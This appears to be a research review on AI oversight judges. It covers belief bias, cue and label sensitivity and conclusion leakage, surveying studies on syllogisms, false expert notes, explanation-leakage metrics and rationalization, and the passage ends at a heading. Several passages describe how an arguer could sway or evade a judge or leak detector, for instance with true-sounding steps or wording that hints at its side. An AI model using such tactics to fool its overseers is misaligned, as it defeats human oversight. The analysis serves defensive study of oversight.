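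In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave the classic account of belief bias in people. Their participants judged syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and often accepted invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. For example, things with engines need oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The bias can also lead people to reject valid arguments. If all mammals walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales walk, but someone who knows that whales swim may say it doesn't.

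A syllogism is a small version of what a modular judge sees: a claim and the items that support it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten language models on syllogisms from a set of 1,280, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. The models had to say whether each argument was valid. The accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, shows the pattern:

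| Syllogism | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |

The study measures bias by the content effect, which is the average of two gaps in accuracy between believable and unbelievable syllogisms, one for valid syllogisms and one for invalid ones. A judge who ignored believability would score 0, and a judge who relied only on it would score 1. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it reasoned first. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

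Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activations when it answered "valid", subtracted the average when it answered "invalid", and did the same for "true" and "false". The two differences pointed in similar directions. Adding the true-minus-false difference to the activations could change a model's answer on whether an argument was valid, so the link is causal. A correction that pushed the activations away from the true-or-false task cut the content effect to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, even without explicit reasoning. An overseer could use this correction only on a model whose internals are accessible.

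Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when the two matched, but the gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

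The average is hard to interpret because this measure doesn't separate belief bias from a general tendency to reject arguments. The dataset counts nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every syllogism without reading it would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and so appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap in the study, 46.9 points, and it accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms. The content effect doesn't have this problem because it compares only arguments of the same validity.

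In both experiments, the believable or unbelievable claim is the step's own conclusion, which a judge must read even when the root claim is hidden. Hiding the root claim therefore can't remove this bias, and an arguer could exploit it by writing steps that sound true, without revealing the root claim.

### Judges who already agree

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, which include matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements. Some arguments are elaborate, and others only assert the claim.

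Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, models could give a 6 or 7 to a bare assertion they agreed with and a 1 or 2 to a well-made argument for the other side. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, though neither offers evidence. Human raters gave both a 1. On the harmful claims, the average gap between opposing versions ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest average gap in the study was 3.4.

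The researchers then examined the explanations that eight of the models gave for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 88% of these failures, the explanation acknowledged that evidence was missing but justified the high score anyway, for instance by calling the claim a "generally accepted truth". Another 11% appealed to a vague consensus, and 1% cited specific sources that were made up. This suggests that telling judges to look for missing evidence would not help much, since most of these explanations already acknowledged it.

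Judges might rate arguments for true claims higher because true claims really are more persuasive. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained copies of a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on either 1,002 documents praising him or 836 criticizing him. After training on praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating of strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the extreme cases, and the average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. The training was intensive, with 40 passes over the documents in one case and 500 in the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an acquired belief can change how a model rates arguments, but weaker evidence of how much bias ordinary training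 produces.

The same bias appeared when seven models graded essays and judged debates. Gemma-2-9B scored well-written essays 3.4 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, while Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by only 0.24. In the debates, the two sides' speeches had the same structure, and the side arguing for the truth scored between 0.4 and 2.2 points higher on harmful topics. The essay result is more relevant to conclusion-blind judging because the conclusion affected the grade for the whole essay.

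Instructions did little to reduce this bias. None of four prompt templates removed it on harmful claims and misinformation, and telling models to set aside their own views made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. A modular judge has a narrower task than rating persuasiveness, so its beliefs may affect its scores less, but the syllogism results suggest that they still have some effect.

### Showing the final choice

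A more direct comparison is to score the same reasoning with and without its answer. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFY*, did this with 40 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service exams. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the reasoning and got only six answers right. Three language models then scored from 0 to 10 how well o1's reasoning agreed with reference solutions, once with o1's final choice included and once without. The scores below are averages over three versions of the reference solution:

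| Judge | Choice shown | Choice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 7.75 | 6.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 8.03 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.05 | 8.25 |

Since 34 of the 40 choices were wrong, showing them should have lowered the scores. Bi and colleagues suspect that an answer makes the reasoning feel complete, and conclude that language models favor completed reasoning. Their data support that conclusion for the two DeepSeek judges but not for Llama, which gave slightly lower scores when the choice was shown. With so few puzzles, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

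The result is a reason to hide the conclusion, but belief bias probably doesn't explain it, because the judges had no evident stake in which shape completed a puzzle. If they were rewarding completeness, a hint that gave the answer away without making the reasoning look finished might not raise the score.

### Labels on a fixed text

Other researchers keep the text fixed and change something irrelevant beside it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models judge pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, with an invented label on each text. For example, one story might be labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge picked the first text when it had the favored label.

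For stories, the date labels made a difference of 71 percentage points with Claude 3 Haiku but only 9 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Calling one author educated and the other uneducated made a difference of 74 points with Qwen3-235B. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect, and in no consistent direction, so judges don't respond to every cue. The average effect across all labels was 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. This fits the idea that cues have more effect when the text doesn't settle which answer is better, and a doubtful step in an argument would be a similar case.

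Although the judges used the labels, they mentioned them in only about 10% of their explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. By contrast, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, but the ethnicity label hardly changed its choices. An overseer therefore can't tell from a judge's explanation whether a hint affected its choice. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test any remedy.

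Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested remedies on five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the judges compared two summaries that the same model had written to say the same thing in different words. Labels identified one summary as a language model's and the other as older software's. These labels were correct, swapped, absent or replaced by an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict after seeing swapped labels and then learned the correct ones.

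Judges who gave a direct verdict changed it after this correction in 76–85% of cases. Asking them to first consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference (76–82%). The rate fell to 5–22% when judges had to write notes with supporting quotations, which were then locked, and score only from those notes.

The researchers also rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. This shifted 4–11% of direct verdicts toward the assertive version, 8–14% when judges used the four criteria, and at most 2% with locked notes. This manipulation is the closest here to wording leakage, because only the phrasing changed. But the judges were rewarding confidence, and an arguer could sound confident without revealing its conclusion.

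Locked notes may look better here than in practice. With the labels hidden, judges using them called 82–94% of the pairs a tie. That is correct for two paraphrases, but a judge who nearly always answers "tie" is hard to sway. The study doesn't show that such a judge would still catch an unsound step. It also reports no confidence intervals, and it is odd that correct labels shifted direct verdicts toward the favored summary while swapped labels hardly did.

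### Judges who can check for themselves

Judges that can look up the facts can still be swayed by such cues. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases or search the web to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. On average, across the judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned 31% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

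In one case, a judge confirmed and stated that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, but still failed the agent because the expert had. In 67–75% of the two Claude models' overturned verdicts, the judge likewise found the right answer and then deferred to the expert. These models also changed their verdicts somewhat more often when they investigated longer. This resembles the 88% figure for persuasiveness, since in both cases the judge had seen the information it needed.

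Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note sometimes helped, when the judge would otherwise have been wrong, so they measured both effects:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
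| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The simple warning worked best, but the researchers wrote both it and the guidance knowing what kind of note the judge would see. It is much less clear how to warn a judge about a hint in the wording of a step, which the judge may not notice. Deferring to an expert's verdict also differs from liking a conclusion, so this experiment shows that judges can set aside good evidence but doesn't give a value for λ.

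### Stronger judges and explicit reasoning

The best reason not to worry about this bias is that good judges seem to have less of it. The four most accurate models on Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms had almost no gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found a similar difference between better and worse judges when they showed them both an answer and the reasoning behind it.

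On one set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers that a weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted from 58% to 88%. It lowered the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 43% to 19%, apparently because Claude used the reasoning to find mistakes. Claude's verdicts were right 84% of the time instead of 76%, but the correct answers it rejected rose from 2% to 10% of all answers.

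Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 rather than from a weaker model. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. Judges accepted fewer answers when the weaker model's reasoning began with four true but irrelevant sentences, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%. A trained arguer would presumably write more like DeepSeek-V3.1 than like the weaker model.

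A more accurate judge isn't always harder to sway, either. Without the false note, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of Brown and colleagues' four judges, at 76%. When the note always pointed away from the truth, Opus became the least accurate, at 47%, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 75% to 67%. Many of the judges in this section are small or several generations old, so the results may not carry over to the best models of late 2026. But this comparison is a reason not to assume the problem disappears as models improve.

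The evidence on explicit reasoning is similarly mixed. Explicit reasoning removed most of the content effect in the two Qwen models. Poddar and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Zahraei and colleagues found that asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. The worst case was OLMo-3 judging debates, where the advantage of the true side grew from 0.36 points to 2.86. Tapwal and colleagues' four criteria likewise made judges more responsive to an assertive tone.

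A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when a procedure can settle the question. A model can work through a syllogism to find out whether it is valid, but when it reasons about how persuasive an essay is, it may only find more reasons for the score it was already inclined to give. If so, hiding the conclusion from the judge helps least with steps in a proof and most with steps that call for judgment, such as inferring from three quotations that a reviewer liked a film.

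### From an open statement to a hint

In all these experiments, the judge sees either the conclusion, a verdict or a label, except where only the tone or the reasoning is changed. None of them tests whether the wording of one step has the same effect when it only faintly hints at a conclusion the judge can't see.

The nearest evidence comes from a weaker version of the false note, in which someone who claims no expertise says they only skimmed the work but think the agent might not have finished. This note overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, about a third as many as the expert's note. Some of the 11% could be random variation, which Brown and colleagues reduced but didn't eliminate by taking the majority of three runs for each verdict. In a separate test, they told a judge that a piece of work contained certain kinds of error and counted how many more errors it then reported. The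 increase was about two thirds smaller when they said the work "possibly" contained the errors instead of "definitely".

So weaker statements seem to have weaker effects, with no obvious point where the effect disappears. But even in the weak note, the writer says outright which verdict they favor. A judge who reads that a trial "gave" a street to pedestrians must first infer which side the argument supports, and may not try to.

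The scoring formula makes a testable prediction. In the earlier example, telling a judge outright that a step supports the closure would raise the step's score by 0.10, and the word "gave" raises it by 0.04, so the word should have 40% of the effect of telling the judge outright. This assumes that the bonus grows in proportion to the judge's confidence. Real judges might ignore a hint until they are fairly sure what it means, so faint hints would have no effect. Or they might resist an open statement but not a hint they don't notice, so hints would have more effect than the formula predicts.

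The experiments also leave open whether judges score a step by the conclusion it supports. In most of the experiments about belief, the judge agreed or disagreed with the claim it was shown. An arguer who leaks its conclusion relies on a less direct effect, in which the judge scores "Buses ran three minutes faster" differently depending on whether it supports a closure the judge likes.

Testing this would require steps that judges find neither attractive nor unattractive in themselves. Some judges would be told the argument's conclusion, some would see only a hint of it in the wording, and the rest would see neutral wording and no conclusion. It would make sense to start with the judges who are told the conclusion, because if knowing it doesn't change their scores, a hint probably won't either.

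## Evidence from written explanations: wording that gives away the answer

Writers who know the answer tend to leave many hints to it in their wording, even when nobody rewards them for doing so. Most of the evidence comes from datasets built to test language understanding. Researchers later found that a model could often predict the answer from a part of the text that shouldn't have revealed it.

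### Predicting the answer from part of the text

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so ideally it would be impossible to predict from the hypothesis alone.

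Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to predict labels from the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

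The workers fell into habits when writing each type of sentence. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "never", or described someone as sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. To write a neutral one, they often added a purpose, as in the example from their instructions, where puppies run "to catch a stick". Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have relied on many small cues. Some of these cues are wording, but others are content, such as the claim that someone is sleeping, so the 67% reflects both kinds of leakage.

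Models trained on both sentences seem to have used the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues retested three of these models, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. They didn't rebalance the data, and they warned against simply deleting the easy examples. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

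In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) did balance the cues in a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that link a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system has to choose whether "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" or "All other search engines redirect to Google" links the reason to the claim.

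BERT, a language model from 2018, chose the correct warrant 77% of the time in its best run, close to the 80% scored by untrained people. When it was given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%. The strongest cue was the word "not". In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. In the test items, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so BERT must have relied mostly on other cues to reach 71%.

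Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. Every warrant was then right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer gave away the answer. BERT's accuracy fell to 53% in its best run and 50% on average.

This is the cleanest fix for leakage in the literature, but an overseer can't easily copy it. It works because the same sentence is used equally often for both sides, whereas an arguer picks a step because it helps one side.

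*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the label from hypotheses alone when language models wrote them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's human-written ones, which suggests that different models leave similar cues. The old cues also remain in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction in that dataset.

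*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how 12 reasoning models answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the choices. The models looked for patterns in the choices, but they also recalled facts and eliminated options. A judge who can reason this way may notice content leakage that a simpler reader would miss.

### Explanations and leakage-adjusted simulatability

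Explanations are closer to the steps of an argument, because the writer knows the answer and gives reasons for it. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a model to predict the answer from a human-written explanation without the question. It was right 97.67% of the time on e-SNLI, which adds explanations to SNLI. On CoS-E, a set of explained common-sense questions, it was right 84.84% of the time with three answer choices and 68.63% with five. Researchers call it label leakage when the text lets a reader infer the answer without following the reasons.

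One e-SNLI explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Anyone who knows the three labels can tell that the answer is "neutral". Annotators were asked to write explanations that made sense on their own, which probably raised the figure. Still, much of this must be content leakage, because giving reasons for an answer usually reveals the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, accept that good explanations leak. They wanted to know whether an explanation also helps a reader in other ways. Their measure, LAS, uses a second model, called the simulator, which tries to predict the answer that the first model gave. It works as follows:

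1. The simulator predicts the answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example goes into the leaking group. Otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group.
3. Each example scores 1 if the simulator is right with both texts and 0 if it is wrong, minus the same score for the question alone. The result is 1, 0 or −1.
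4. LAS is the average of the two groups' average scores.

Let x be the question, e the explanation and ŷ the first model's answer, and let 1[ŷ | …] equal 1 when the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from what follows the bar. For the group with leakage label k (1 for leaking, 0 for non-leaking), which contains n_k examples,

LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]), and LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Four invented examples show the calculation:

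| Example | Right from explanation alone | Right from question alone | Right from both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| D | no | no | yes | 1 |

A, B and C leak, so LAS₁ = (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. D doesn't, so LAS₀ = 1. LAS is the average of the two, (0.33 + 1)/2 = 0.67, while a plain average of the four scores would be 0.50. Weighting the groups equally keeps the many leaking explanations from outweighing the few others, but here it also gives D half the weight.

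Human explanations scored 14.7 percentage points on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The best of the four model designs scored 10.3 and 6.7. This design was given each possible answer, wrote a separate explanation defending each one, and then chose among them.

The two groups separate leaking from non-leaking text only crudely. A simulator that guessed at random among three answers would put a third of the explanations in the leaking group. LAS also doesn't separate wording from content, because it counts an explanation as leaking whether its wording or its content gives the answer away.

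Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations on a five-point scale. Of the simulator's three predictions, the one made from the explanation alone best predicted these ratings. On CoS-E, leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and non-leaking ones 2.44. On e-SNLI, the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. The gaps are small, and they may arise only because good explanations leak more often. But if the pattern holds more widely, a writer trained on such ratings would learn to leak answers even if no rater favored a particular one.

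In a further experiment, the explainer was trained to help the simulator when the simulator saw both the input and the explanation, and penalized when the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. For one design on CoS-E, the share of explanations that leaked the answer fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. The LAS scores changed little, and only one of four changes was statistically significant.

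### REV, RORA and their successors

An explanation can score well on LAS by restating the answer in a full sentence. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, found that LAS gave quite high scores to empty restatements such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Their own measure, REV, gives credit only for what an explanation adds to a restatement like this. If b is the restatement, r the explanation and y the answer, then

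REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where g and g′ are models trained to predict the answer with and without the explanation. If the restatement alone gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and adding the explanation raises it to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero.

The difficulty is that b already contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that if g′ can read the answer from b, even an excellent explanation adds nothing. Their alternative uses three stages to try to make the evaluator ignore the words that leak the answer.

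First, a small model learns to predict the answer from explanations alone. It is deliberately too weak to follow the reasoning, so it has to rely on telltale words. The researchers then measure how much each word contributes to the model's predictions, average this over the dataset, and mark the words above a threshold.

Then another model replaces the marked words, once for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, this produces one version with words that usually go with "yes" and one with words that usually go with "no". The correct answer stays the same in both.

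Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions. A penalty pushes it to predict in a way that works equally well on every version, so it can't rely on the words that change. The RORA score is the log-probability this evaluator assigns to the right answer when given the explanation, minus the log-probability from the question alone.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that come with human-written lists of relevant facts. The scales differ, so the scores are comparable only within a column:

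| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA without its three stages | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Only the full version of RORA ranks both sets of facts above both empty explanations, and adding the answer barely changes its score. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. RORA also correlated better with human ratings of model-written explanations (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). Its penalty needs tuning, because if it is too strong, the evaluator ignores nearly everything and all scores approach zero.

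Jiang and colleagues replace the marked words instead of blanking them out because a blank can still reveal what was removed. In English, "not" usually follows an auxiliary verb, so a blank between an auxiliary and a verb in the right form still reveals a negation. In their pilot experiments, models learned to use such traces. An editor who only deletes suspicious words from an arguer's steps could leave the same kind of trace.

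RORA's first stage would be an easy way to list the words that reveal an arguer's side. But the leak in this test stated the answer outright, and a trained arguer would probably be subtler. A cue that depends on the subject, like "did not" in the high-street example, would also tend to disappear in the averaging.

Later work hasn't settled on a measure that controls for leakage. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, scores an explanation by how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer. This is essentially RORA without its three stages, and "The answer is True" scored highest under that version.

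In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show two opposite ways a test of explanations can fail. Language models had to predict how a classifier would label texts, for example by the profession of the person described. When the models could see the real labels, they mostly solved the task themselves and made little use of the explanations. On one set of professions, an explanation that listed words about teeth and dentistry as signs of "dentist" did no better than one that listed "professor" and "scholarship" as signs against it (both 71.2%).

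Replacing the labels with "Class_0" and "Class_1" forces the models to use the explanations. But the best explanation was then one that named the hidden class, for instance by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaking explanation like this in every such test, to check whether leakage raises the score.

A version of the first problem also affects tests of conclusion leakage. Judges may guess the hidden conclusion because it is the more plausible side of the question, even if the step gives no hint. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group of judges who know the topic but see no step, and only accuracy above theirs counts as leakage.

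### Reasoning written toward a known answer

The closest recent evidence on writers who know the answer comes from training reasoning models. Developers often have a model write many solutions, keep those that reach the correct answer and train on them. When the model can't solve a problem, they may show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how showing the model the answer affects the solutions.

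The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems twice, once seeing only the problem (the "blind" solutions) and once also seeing the correct answer and writing a reasoning trace that arrived at it. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a standard test, the copy trained on the blind solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on solutions written toward the answer scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad-style problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Cutting the blind solutions to the length of the others made almost no difference (95.0%), so length doesn't explain the gap.

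To separate seeing the answer from arguing toward it, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction:

| What the writer saw and had to do | MATH-500 score after training |
|---|---|
| Saw the answer, wrote reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% |
| Saw the answer, derived the solution first and stated the answer at the end | 90.7% |
| Saw the answer, first neutral instruction | 93.7% |
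| Saw the answer, second neutral instruction | 94.3% |
| Did not see the answer | 95.1% |

So most of the harm came from the instruction to argue toward the answer. Seeing the answer without that instruction lowered the score by only about one point. The drop may have been closer to two, because the neutral versions used a slightly different training setup, in which a copy that did not see the answer scored 96.2%.

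The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the solutions written toward it, compared with 26.6% of the blind ones. A copy trained only on these early-answer solutions scored 64.2%, while one trained on blind solutions to the same problems scored 94.0%. Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each early-answer solution, about 1.4% of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8%. The remaining gap of about five points suggests that other differences in the text also lowered the score.

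They argue that filtering for correctness cannot detect this damage, because every solution that passes is correct. In programming, too, solutions that passed all their tests still lowered a trained copy's score by 9.5 points. A medical study, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), gives some support for the general point. On 784 questions that a model answered correctly both before and after training on another model's reasoning, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

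Lee and colleagues measured how well a model learns from the text, not whether a reader can guess a hidden conclusion. Stating the answer early is the plainest form of conclusion leakage, and anyone checking the steps could catch it. A modular judge also sees more than their filter, which checks only the final answer. But a solution that states its answer early can still be sound in every step. The harm also seems limited to problems that need a derivation, since the trained copies did about equally well on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

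### Keeping the writer ignorant

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues recommend hiding the answer from the writer. For arguments, this would mean giving the arguer a question and the evidence, but no side to defend.

Explanations written without access to the answer still reveal it, though less often. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations by a model trained without answers with explanations by one trained to answer and explain together. On CoS-E with three choices, their reader recovered the correct answer from 53% of the first kind and 62% of the second. On e-SNLI, the figures were 89% and 91%. Some of the difference may come from explanations that argued clearly for a wrong answer, which this comparison counts as not revealing the correct one. A writer who starts without the answer also forms a view while writing. Half of Lee and colleagues' blind solutions had stated the answer by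 59% of the way through, so the rest of each was written with the conclusion already stated.

If a writer who isn't shown the answer can't find it, they produce no usable argument. But adding solutions written to reach the known answer, for the problems that the model had failed, lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%.

An advocate assigned to a side can't use the remedy, because the advocate already knows the conclusion and has to write reasoning that arrives at it, which is the instruction that did the most harm. Telling the advocate to derive first doesn't work either, because an honest derivation may support the other side. The answer shown in Lee and colleagues' experiment was always correct, so a real derivation existed, but there is none for an advocate whose assigned conclusion is false.

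This matters because some oversight schemes need advocates. Debate assigns each AI system a side, as does the check that asks for the best arguments for "x" and for "not x". At most, an advocate could choose the claims and leave the wording to a writer who doesn't know the side. That might keep the wording from revealing the side, but the choice of claims would still reveal it.

### When a reader finds nothing

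A model trained to guess the conclusion from the steps may fail even when the steps leak it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) show why in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict something harmless about a tweet, such as whether its emojis were positive or negative. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from each network's internal representation of the tweet, and trained the network to make the adversary fail.

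The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, so the information seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new reader with the same design as the adversary on the same data:

| Task and hidden attribute | New reader, network trained without an adversary | New reader, network trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
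| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary had removed very little of the information about gender and age, although its own accuracy suggested that it had removed all of it. The new reader was more accurate on tweets that the network hadn't seen in training, scoring 59.7% instead of 56.0% for race in the sentiment task. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of up to five adversaries helped in some cases, but none removed all the information.

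This is probably because the adversary trains against a network that keeps changing, while the new reader trains on a fixed one. An arguer penalized whenever a leak detector guesses its side would be in the same position as the network. It might learn to evade that detector and still reveal its side to others. The percentages don't carry over to arguments, because these readers worked from internal representations rather than sentences. But anyone measuring leakage in arguments should still freeze the arguer and train new readers on its steps.

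People and models each miss some leaks that the other finds, so the choice of reader matters even when nobody is trying to evade it. Hase and colleagues took the simulator's role themselves for 600 examples, guessing the answer from the explanation alone. The model had failed on 214 of these, and the researchers guessed 87 of them correctly (41%), somewhat more than the third expected by chance. They failed on 45 of the other 386, where the model had succeeded.

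*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a general-purpose language model as its main reader, partly because readers trained for the task can overfit to spurious features of the text. That makes sense for testing whether explanations are useful, but a reader used to measure leakage should find spurious features that also predict the answer in new text.

A null result is stronger evidence if the reader has first shown that it can detect a planted hint. An auditor could add a hint of known strength to some of the steps, such as a phrase that appears in 60% of arguments for one side and 40% for the other. A reader that misses this hint would probably also miss an equally strong one from the arguer.

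## Evidence from systems trained together: intermediate steps that carry the answer

In one line of research on interpretable neural networks, researchers train two networks together, and one chooses what the other reads. Both score better if the choice itself reveals the answer, whereas the crowd workers who wrote SNLI had no incentive to reveal the labels. These experiments are the closest evidence from training that a system can learn to pass its answer through harmless-looking text. The main doubt is whether the results carry over to a judge who doesn't learn along with the arguer.

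### A selector and a reader

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced selective rationalization in 2016 as a way to show which words a text classifier bases its prediction on. One network, the selector (usually called the generator), processes a document, such as a beer review, and picks out a small share of the words. A second network, the reader (or predictor), receives only those words and predicts a label, such as whether the reviewer liked how the beer looked. The training data doesn't mark which words matter. Training adjusts both networks to make the prediction correct, and penalizes the selector for picking too many words or scattering them over too many fragments.

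The selector takes the document X and produces a mask M, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The reader gets Z = M ∘ X, the kept words in their original places. Both networks minimize the reader's log loss on the label Y given Z.

The reader sees only the selected words, but it can base its prediction on which words the selector chose as well as on what they mean. So the selected words may not be the reasons for the prediction.

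### How a code develops

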